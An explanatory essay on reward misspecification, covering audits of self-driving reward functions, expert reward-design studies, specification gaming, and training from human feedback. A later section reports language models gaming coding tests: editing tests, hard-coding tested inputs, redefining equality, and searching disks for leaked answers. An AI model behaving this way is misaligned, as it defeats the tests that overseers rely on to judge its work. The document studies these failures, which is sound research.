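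Inexpressibility is a more serious problem for goals that involve order, counting, risk or keeping options open, especially if the agent will work in places its designer has never seen. Subramani and colleagues note that many methods for learning a reward from people also assume that the reward is Markov, including the one Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip. The people who compared the clips could have seen whether the robot alternated forward and backward flips. But a reward model that scores each moment separately could not have represented a preference for alternating, unless the robot's state recorded the direction of the last flip. Inexpressible tasks are therefore a good reason to give rewards more memory, but only a weak reason to prefer human feedback to a written function.

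## How well do experts do when they write reward functions?

Suitable reward functions exist for most everyday tasks, so it matters how often skilled people manage to write one. Few studies have examined this. In the most detailed one, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues audited 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They included every such publication they could find from the top robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They examined ten closely, usually after corresponding in detail with the researchers.

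### Why driving is hard to score

A self-driving car should make progress, avoid collisions, obey the law, save fuel and give its passengers a pleasant ride, without harming anyone outside the car. To write a reward function for it, a designer has to measure each of these attributes and combine the measurements into one number. Knox and colleagues tried to define three of the attributes and had difficulty with each one.

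The obvious measure of progress, the share of the route that the car covers, gives the same average score to a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway and to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second for their own commutes. Breaking the law can lead to fines, hours in court or time in prison, and it isn't obvious how to weigh these against each other. Passengers may be frightened when a driver brakes late, even if the car was never in danger, so a count of collisions misses part of their experience. A survey after every ride would be a nuisance, and people's reports about themselves are biased. A newer paper, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, turns "minimize passenger discomfort" into a number for passenger satisfaction in a driving example, but leaves open how to obtain the number.

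Driving also affects many groups, including passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents. Their interests conflict, and the right balance may differ between regions or companies, so one reward function may not suit every car.

Designers have no accepted way to test a finished reward function. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a function matches the interests of the people it affects. In their experience, designers train an agent, watch what it does, and consider whether the function caused any behavior they dislike.

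Finally, much of the value of a drive depends on how it ends, so the reward is sparse. As with table-clearing, this tempts designers to add hints, here rewards for driving in a particular style. Researchers call this reward shaping.

Knox and colleagues suggest that expressing every outcome in money might at least solve the problem of units. Governments already do this for some outcomes that seem impossible to price. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.6 million per life when it weighed small changes in the risk of death against costs.

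### Eight checks

The audit uses eight checks that a designer can apply to any reward function:

1. Look for rewards that encourage a way of doing the task, and make sure they cannot change which behaviour is best.
2. Take two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way, and see whether their returns agree.
3. Work out how much risk the function accepts, and compare that with the risk people accept.
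4. Watch trained agents for bad behaviour that earns extra reward, such as driving in circles to collect the reward for progress again and again.
5. Look for outcomes that the function omits.
6. Look for outcomes that it counts twice. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both charge for the same dent.
7. Ask whether the designer tuned the function by trial and error to make an agent perform better.
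8. Ask whether the publication describes the whole problem, including when a drive ends and how long a time step lasts. Only one of the ten that Knox and colleagues examined closely did so.

A function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Failing one of the last four is only a warning.

Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly rewarded a style of driving, and two more arguably did. Their reward functions encouraged the car to stay near the middle of its lane, steer straight, overtake, or keep its distance from other vehicles. These habits are usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

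Designers can add shaping rewards in ways that provably leave the best policy unchanged. Eight of the ten closely examined publications used shaping, but none mentioned such a guarantee or separated the shaping from the reward that defined the task. Only two acknowledged using it. One of these, about a car-racing video game, reported that its cars did not take the best racing line, partly because the reward kept them to the middle of the track.

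### A crash or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten publications' reward functions, since collisions were apparently impossible in the tenth's task. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher return than the parked car.

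The usual reason is that the function rewards speed or distance at every step, and those rewards add up to far more than the penalty for a crash. One function gives up to 5 points every tenth of a second and subtracts 10 for a collision, which the car can gain back in a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that crashes halfway through a 125-metre trip scores 601.5 points. A parked car scores −50, because it loses a little on every step until time runs out.

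All nine functions give a safe arrival a higher return than a crash, so an agent that has already set out still gains by avoiding collisions. But most of the functions give the agent the wrong incentive when it is deciding whether to set out at all. Human drivers sometimes decide not to in severe weather.

One of the seven functions came from the racing game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Without it, the count is six out of eight. The returns also depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, which Knox and colleagues list. They expect that other reasonable choices would not change the overall result.

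### How many crashes a reward function accepts

The other two functions rank the parked car above the crash, as they should, but they may still accept too much risk. To find out, suppose that a car which sets out either arrives, with probability *p*, or crashes halfway. For some value of *p*, driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

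Here G is the return of each outcome. Training favours driving if the car's real chance of arriving is higher than this *p*, and staying parked if it is lower.

As an example, take a function that gives 0 for staying parked, 100 for a successful trip of 10 km, and −50 for a crash halfway. Then:

0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), so p = 1/3

Driving is worthwhile under this function even if two trips in three end in a crash. Knox and colleagues convert *p* into a distance:

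km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips for each crash, here one half. The added 0.5 is the half-trip that the car completes before it crashes. This gives (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10, so one crash every 10 km is acceptable under this function. This is hard to see from the function itself, because −50 seems a severe penalty next to a reward of 100.

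The two real functions came out at about 0.11 km and 1.02 km per crash. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to allow for the alcohol. Even under the stricter function, the acceptable crash rate is about 2,000 times that estimate. So none of the nine functions required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. The comparison is a little unfair, since a simulator counts every collision and the police hear mainly about the serious ones, but that could hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

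The penalty would have to be very large to fix this. Suppose the designer of the 10 km example wants at least a million kilometres per crash. The car must then complete 99,999.5 successful trips for each crash. Those trips earn 9,999,950 points, so a crash must return about minus 10 million for driving to be no better than staying parked at that crash rate.

Such a large penalty can prevent an agent from learning to drive. A beginner that crashes on half its trips would average about −5 million points per trip, compared with 0 for staying parked. Even if it improved to one crash in a thousand trips, it would still average about −9,900. Because staying parked scores higher, the learning algorithm trains the agent not to move, and the agent never gets the practice it needs to drive more safely.

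Knox and colleagues think designers can avoid this problem by starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or by starting with a small penalty for crashes and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They leave it to later research to show that these methods work in practice.

The audit covers published research, and in most of the publications it examined closely, the cars were trained in simulators or a video game. Researchers who want to show that an algorithm can learn to steer may not care how their reward function scores a car that stays still. A company that puts cars on public roads has far more reason to care, and can add safeguards that do not depend on the reward function. The results are therefore little evidence of how safe any deployed car is, but they do show that specialists published reward functions with faults that a few lines of arithmetic would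 have revealed.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner later found similar problems in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), though they covered some of the same publications. They report that most designers added up the terms for safety, progress and other goals, with no way to settle conflicts between them. Nine publications left out comfort. The simplest safety terms gave every collision the same penalty, whether the car scraped something at low speed or hit a pedestrian at high speed. The only method they found for validating a reward function was Knox and colleagues' set of checks, and they considered some of these impractical to carry out by hand for a task as complicated as driving.

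### Tuning until the agent behaves

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had chosen some terms, trained an agent, and adjusted the terms or their weights until they were satisfied with how it drove. Experts outside driving also work this way. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

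Trial and error does catch some mistakes. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving research, and suspect that designers had found them in testing and tuned them away. They also don't object to designers changing a function after an agent's behaviour has taught them something about what they want. But designers usually tune the function with a single learning algorithm and fairly short training runs, and Knox and colleagues worry that the result may work only under those conditions.

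Booth and colleagues tested this with Hungry Thirsty, a small game on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it then has to return to the water. The true objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. A reward function for the game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

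They let each number take one of nine values, discarded the combinations that were obviously wrong, and trained agents on the remaining 5,196 functions. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm, such as how much it discounts later rewards, and trained new agents on the same functions. If some functions were simply better than others, the functions would have ranked similarly both times. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

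Changing the algorithm itself had much the same effect. The rankings of 107 reward functions that people had written had a correlation of 0.25 for one pair of algorithms and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five pairs. An agent trained with one function stayed fed for about 232,000 of its million training steps under one algorithm and for 107 steps under another. The gap narrowed when Booth and colleagues repeated the test 30 times, but it did not disappear.

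Some of this reshuffling may be luck, because they trained only ten agents for each function. However, the differences held up when they repeated the most extreme cases from the first experiment 1,000 times. This is also a problem for research that compares algorithms. An algorithm may win only because somebody tuned the reward function to suit it.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward function for the same game. The participants came from four American research universities, and more than half were PhD students. All had studied or worked with reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 people worked with a six-by-six grid and struggled so much that the researchers gave the others a four-by-four one.

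To judge the reward functions separately from the algorithms, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each person's final function and checked how long it kept the agent fed. Of the 30 functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when the two were as far apart as possible. So 16 of the 30 experts (53%) submitted a function that failed in at least some layouts of a very simple game.

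The main cause was that experts scored each state by itself. In 83% of the sessions, the expert said something like "this is the best state, so it gets 1, and this is the worst, so it gets −1". But training maximises the sum of the rewards, so how long the agent can stay in each state and what it has to go through to get there also matter. Only 30% of the experts mentioned anything like this.

One participant chose these values:

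| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best and worst states look right, but when the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid, the best policy under this function is to stay at the water and never eat. An agent at the food can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns about 10 points. It then loses about 9 points on the walk back because it is hungry and thirsty all the way, leaving it with about 1. Drinking for those nineteen steps would have earned it at least 3. The designer of the table-clearing robot made a similar mistake by giving a point for every delivery.

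Nearly all participants (97%) added rewards for something other than being fed, usually to encourage drinking. These additions were unnecessary because every available algorithm could learn the game from the plain objective of one point for each step without hunger.

Like the example of the chess program that hoards captured pieces, the study is therefore weak evidence that objectives are hard to specify. It is better evidence that trained people are poor at predicting what an agent will do to maximise a sum. They would need to predict this for a real task too, where they may have no simple objective to use instead.

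Booth and colleagues also concluded that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their reward functions to an algorithm, but this figure is less convincing. They counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier function did much better than the final one under any of three standard algorithms, and they did not test the algorithm the participant had chosen. Some of the 15 may simply have picked a worse function. The study also covers only one game, and participants had an hour, much less than a designer would spend on a real project.

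### Giving designers a score

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested whether designers do better with help. They asked 11 practitioners to choose the better reward function in each of several pairs for Hungry Thirsty, drawing on functions that people had written for Booth and colleagues. Without help, the practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each function matched an expert's preferences, they chose correctly 93% of the time.

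The score compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by return. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a car that gets 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A trip with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing is then worth 9 − 5 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings of these four options agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

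In this study, the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the game's true objective, so the score revealed much of that objective. For a task like driving, someone would first have to watch the trajectories and rank them.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real design work. Another 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, set the eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. They saw 15 pairs of video clips that one of the researchers had judged by hand, and the return that their current weights gave each clip. Six of them also received the agreement score.

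Agents trained on the functions from the five people without the score landed on the pad in 20% of attempts on average, compared with 63% for the group with the score. The groups are very small, and the standard error of the 20% is 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's function worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The people without the score also had a harder job than most designers, because they could not train an agent to see what their weights would do. They still made an average of 50 adjustments, compared with 44 for those with the score.

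Reward functions that other researchers rely on can also have faults. *HumanoidBench*, a set of tasks for simulated human-shaped robots, includes reward functions for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found that robots could score well on them by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. It also notes that language models now often write better reward functions than people do.

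In both of Muslimani and colleagues' studies, the extra help was a ranking of behaviour, which designers used to correct a reward function they still chose or tuned by hand. The 2026 study also trained a reward model directly on such preferences, which removes the need to tune weights. But Knox and colleagues warn that a learned reward function for driving needs checking just as much as a hand-written one, since nobody has a correct function to compare it with. The parked-car test works equally well on both kinds of function.

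## What happens when a slightly wrong objective is pursued hard?

A reward function can correctly score every attempt its designer has checked and still lead to bad behaviour. Designers mostly check ordinary attempts at a task, while training searches for whatever scores highest. If the function scores some odd way of doing the task too highly, a thorough search will probably find it.

### Searching for the designer's mistake

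Suppose a courier company gives its delivery robot one point for each parcel it delivers. The score doesn't count breakages, but each broken parcel costs the company as much as two deliveries earn. The robot can carry parcels to the door, delivering up to 10 an hour and breaking none, or throw them from the pavement, delivering 12 an hour and breaking five. Throwing scores 12 points an hour but is worth only 12 − 2 × 5 = 2 deliveries to the company.

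As long as the robot carries its parcels, the score and the true value are equal. Suppose that 99 in every 100 policies it might try involve carrying parcels, at speeds spread evenly between 4 and 10 an hour, and the other involves throwing them. Across all these policies, the correlation between score and true value is about 0.85. A designer who watches ten policies at random has a 90% chance of never seeing a throw.

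We can picture training as trying some number of policies and keeping the one with the highest score. (Real training improves a policy step by step, but it also moves towards higher scores.) On average, this gives:

| Policies tried | Score of the one kept | True value of the one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 12.0 | 2.1 |

A little search improves the robot because it finds policies that carry faster. With more search, the score keeps rising, but the true value falls well below that of a policy picked at random.

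The omission does harm only because throwing scores higher than the best carrying. If the robot could throw only nine parcels an hour, a thorough search would select fast carrying, and the company might never learn that its score was incomplete.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known real case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20%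 higher on average than human players.

The score presumably measured racing well enough when people played, because players usually want to finish the race, and they pass most of the targets while trying. Nothing in the agent's training favoured finishing, so its score was no longer a good measure of how well it raced.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues included the CoastRunners boat in *Specification gaming* (2020), a collection of around 60 cases. They blame the points awarded for hitting targets, which they treat as a shaping reward, much like points for captures in chess. CoastRunners is therefore good evidence that agents exploit faulty rewards, but weak evidence that objectives are hard to write, because a program can easily detect a boat crossing the finish line.

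In another of their cases, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A better rule would also require the red block to be the right way up and lined up with the blue one, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that such conditions are easy to miss. Other cases involve faults in the simulator. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

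We can't estimate how often proxies fail from a collection like this, because nobody collects the cases in which a proxy worked. Searching for high scores can also produce surprises that designers welcome. Krakovna and colleagues mention move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and was pivotal in the match. AlphaGo's objective was to win at Go, which was also what its designers wanted, so there was no gap between the two to exploit.

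Managers had met the problem long before. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article, Kerr (1995) observed that people find out what earns rewards and then do it, or pretend to, often neglecting nearly everything else. One of his examples, quoted in *on folly of universities* (2013), is that society hopes teachers will not neglect their teaching but rewards them almost entirely for research. Stollak (2012), in *Politics and Work*, summarises an example about soldiers, who went home from the Second World War once it was won but from Vietnam at the end of a tour of duty, whether or not the war was being won.

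In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied that this can be sensible, because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A university that pays for research may still get decent teaching if its lecturers care about their students. That defence depends on people having motives besides the reward, and an agent trained from scratch, like the one in the boat race, has none.

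### Nine faulty rewards

Krakovna and colleagues argued that small faults in a reward matter more as algorithms improve, since a weak algorithm may miss a loophole that a strong one finds. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated tasks:

- **Traffic:** control a few self-driving cars among others that drive as people do.
- **Covid:** tighten or relax restrictions in a population based on Austin, Texas.
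- **Insulin:** give doses to a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- **Riverraid:** fly a plane in an Atari game.

Pan and colleagues chose a "true" reward for each task and wrote nine proxies with deliberate faults. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right kind of thing in too small an area. They trained agents on each proxy and graded them on the true reward. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

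| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Covid | Too little weight on health | No | No |
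| Covid | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of financial cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. In one case, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the proxy for short journeys is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let their car join, which slowed the others slightly. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road and left it there, which kept the average speed high but left the people in that car stuck. For example, if ten cars drive at 100 km/h while one stands still, the average is 91 km/h. If the eleventh car joins and all of them slow to 80 km/h, the average is only 80.

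Most of the faulty proxies were not obviously bad, because they had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, as in the courier example. The correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents early in training, but still high. Training time could also matter where network size did not. With the Riverraid proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

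Pan and colleagues chose the faults, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often real reward functions fail. That count also depends on what they treated as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks better protected the patient from dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counts as a failure only because the true reward was the cost to a patient who is short of money. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. A patient with good insurance would probably prefer the larger networks' treatment.

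The sudden shifts are more worrying than the count, because a designer who tested a series of small networks on the motorway could have seen steady results and expected them to continue. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each one with a policy that people had already approved. Each of their several detectors did poorly on at least one task. There, when given one bad policy and one acceptable policy, the detector picked out the bad one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

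### Passing the test without doing the task

Developers now train many language models to write software by rewarding them when their code passes automatic tests. The tests are a proxy for working code. *Countdown-Code* (2026) let models edit the tests as well as the solution. During training, models that could honestly solve its mathematical problems switched to easier ways of getting the reward.

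*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often finished models do this. It took tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, and altered the tests to contradict the instructions. In a simplified example, the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires it to reject 7. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by cheating.

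OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the programming tasks in which one test required a wrong answer, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. Some models cheated by editing the tests. Others wrote code that returned a special answer for the tested input, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. On shorter programming puzzles where one test required a wrong answer, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

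Some of the newest models do far better. In late 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Other new models cheated far more often on the same test. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

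However, cheating rates depend heavily on which shortcuts the testers offer. *CheatBench* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, covers tasks from mathematics to office work. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating on it, the lowest of any model. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, an earlier version of Fable, cheated in 5% of certain game tasks but in 100% of the knowledge-work scenarios, such as writing reports. CheatBench does not explicitly forbid its shortcuts, so some of this behaviour is less blatant than editing a test after being told not to. But the *CheatBench* paper warns against taking comfort in a low score, because it shows only that an agent ignored the particular opportunities the researchers planted.

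Agents may also study the scoring system itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents whose main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation was scored.

### Can designers just fix the bugs?

Designers can often fix these failures like ordinary bugs. An agent exposes a mistake, the designer corrects it, and the next version works. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its coding models were copying the official fix from a project's version history or from spare copies of the finished code. The developers deleted the history and the copies, and protected the test files from changes.

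Such repairs can be very effective. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as a nearby file containing the answers. Restricting access to files, protecting the scoring program and checking intermediate steps cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before. Zhong and colleagues reduced successful cheating to nearly zero by hiding the tests, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting the model give up and flag the problem for a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

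Closing a loophole does not stop a model from looking for others. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult tasks after removing the later project history and blocking the network, so the models could not look up the answers. Nearly every model still tried to, mostly on the hardest tasks, and some searched the rest of the disk after finding nothing in the version history. Gui argues that the models had learned to do this in training environments where the answers did leak.

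Telling models not to cheat has similar limits. In the training runs of *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), prohibitions delayed and reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it.

It is less clear whether fixes will hold as models improve. Thaman also made the tasks harder while leaving the same shortcuts available, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, which is too small a change to mean much on its own, but a rise across all 13 models is hard to attribute to chance. Better models will be given harder tasks and may find subtler exploits, so Thaman expects repairs to bring diminishing returns unless evaluations keep improving. Anthropic said in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove faulty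 training environments.

Other results are more encouraging. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see and tests they could not. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but that newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. However, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that more capable models use more sophisticated hacks.

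Capability alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats, and the developer's training choices seem to matter a great deal. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that started from the same base. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, did so in 0.6%. Their training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. If developers can train a model to leave shortcuts alone, low cheating rates don't show that the tests now capture everything the developers want. A model could pass every test without cheating and still write code that is hard to maintain.

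The sceptic also assumes that somebody will notice the fault. Anyone who watches the boat for a minute can see it going in circles, and anyone who reads the log can see when a coding agent has copied the official fix. A recommender that gradually makes its users' lives worse leaves no such evidence, so its designer may not know that anything needs fixing. Designers who do notice a fault are already using human judgement to correct the objective, one fault at a time. Training on human feedback makes that correction part of learning, although an agent can exploit a learned reward model too.

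## How does human feedback replace a written objective, and where does it fall short?

When designers patch a reward function after watching an agent misbehave, they accept that the function was only an attempt to describe what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed designing the agent to view the function the same way. The agent would treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and could combine it with other evidence, such as demonstrations and comparisons.

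### A written reward as evidence

In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, and her reward function works well there. The robot then encounters lava, which the function does not cover. If the robot follows the function literally, it may drive into the lava.

The remedy starts from an assumption about Alice. She is more likely to write a function if it leads to good behaviour in the places she has in mind:

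P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written function produces on Alice's test maps, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The robot infers which true rewards could have led Alice to write the function she did.

Suppose it considers three possible rewards for crossing the lava: −10, 0 and +10. On maps without lava, all three lead to the same behaviour, so Alice's function gives no reason to favour one over another. If they were equally likely before it saw her function, they are equally likely afterwards.

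Uncertainty alone does not protect the robot. The three possible rewards for lava average 0, so a robot that maximises its average reward will cross the lava to avoid a detour that loses 2 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead judges each route by its lowest possible reward. The lava then scores −10 and the detour −2, so the robot takes the detour. In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally.

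The same caution would make the robot avoid a pot of gold that Alice had never mentioned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to collect more evidence by asking her follow-up questions.

### Feedback as a choice

*Inverse Reward Design* covers only written rewards, but *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) puts several kinds of feedback into one form. Each is a choice from a set of options, and people are more likely to choose an option if its reward is higher:

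P(option) = exp(β × its reward) / the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

For the table-clearing robot, the choices might look like this:

| Feedback | What the householder does | The options |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two videos | The two videos |
| Demonstration | Clears the table while the robot records it | Everything they could have done instead |
| Correction | Pushes the robot's arm away from the wall | Every push they could have given |
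| Written reward | Writes a formula | Every formula they could have written |

All four take the same form, so a robot can learn from them together. A demonstration gives the robot more information than a comparison, because the householder chose it from an enormous number of options rather than from two. Christiano and colleagues still chose comparisons, partly because people struggle to demonstrate movements for a robot that has many joints and is shaped nothing like a human.

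### Clips, choices and a reward model

Their method repeats six steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment, at first more or less at random.
2. The program cuts its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and selects pairs to show.
3. A person picks the better clip of each pair, calls it a tie, or says that the two can't be compared.
4. The program adjusts a reward model, a neural network that gives a number to each step of behaviour, so that it predicts these choices better.
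5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
6. The new policy behaves differently, so the program shows the person new clips.

To select pairs of clips, the program trains several reward models and looks for pairs on which they disagree. On some tasks, however, choosing pairs at random worked better.

The reward model predicts choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards of clips A and B, then:

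P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the formula for choices above, with two options. Suppose clip A shows the robot starting to turn over, and the reward model gives its three steps 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, for a total of 2.0. Clip B shows a small hop and totals 1.0. Then P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

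Training the reward model means making its predictions fit the recorded choices. For each comparison, the program computes a loss:

loss = −log P(the clip that the person chose)

The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chooses A and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they choose B. The program adds up the losses over all comparisons so far, counting a tie as half a choice for each clip, and changes the network to reduce the total. Choosing B would therefore raise the predicted reward for hops and lower it for turning over. The person doesn't mark which moment in a clip made the difference, but the model can learn this from many clips that overlap in some respects and differ in others.

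People also press the wrong button. If A led by 10 points and the person chose B by mistake, the loss would be about 10, and the program might distort the whole model to fit that one answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. B then always has at least a 5% chance of being chosen, so the loss is never more than about 3.

The results were impressive for 2017. On eight simulated robotics tasks, most of which involved moving around, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained the same way on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps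 because short clips of that game are confusing. The backflip took 900 comparisons and about 70 hours of simulated practice.

People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and each experiment with real feedback took between half an hour and five hours of their time. At the American minimum wage, the comparisons for one Atari game cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing.

### From robots to summaries

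Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to language. They asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on the choices with the same loss, and then trained a language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. They also penalised the language model for drifting away from its starting point:

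reward = reward model's score − β × log(probability of the summary now / probability at the start)

With β = 0.1, a summary that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points. This penalty encourages variety and keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries. Some of the improvement came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, but adjusting for length lowered their score by only about 5 percentage points. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect equally good demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that comparisons were the best way to spend the money.

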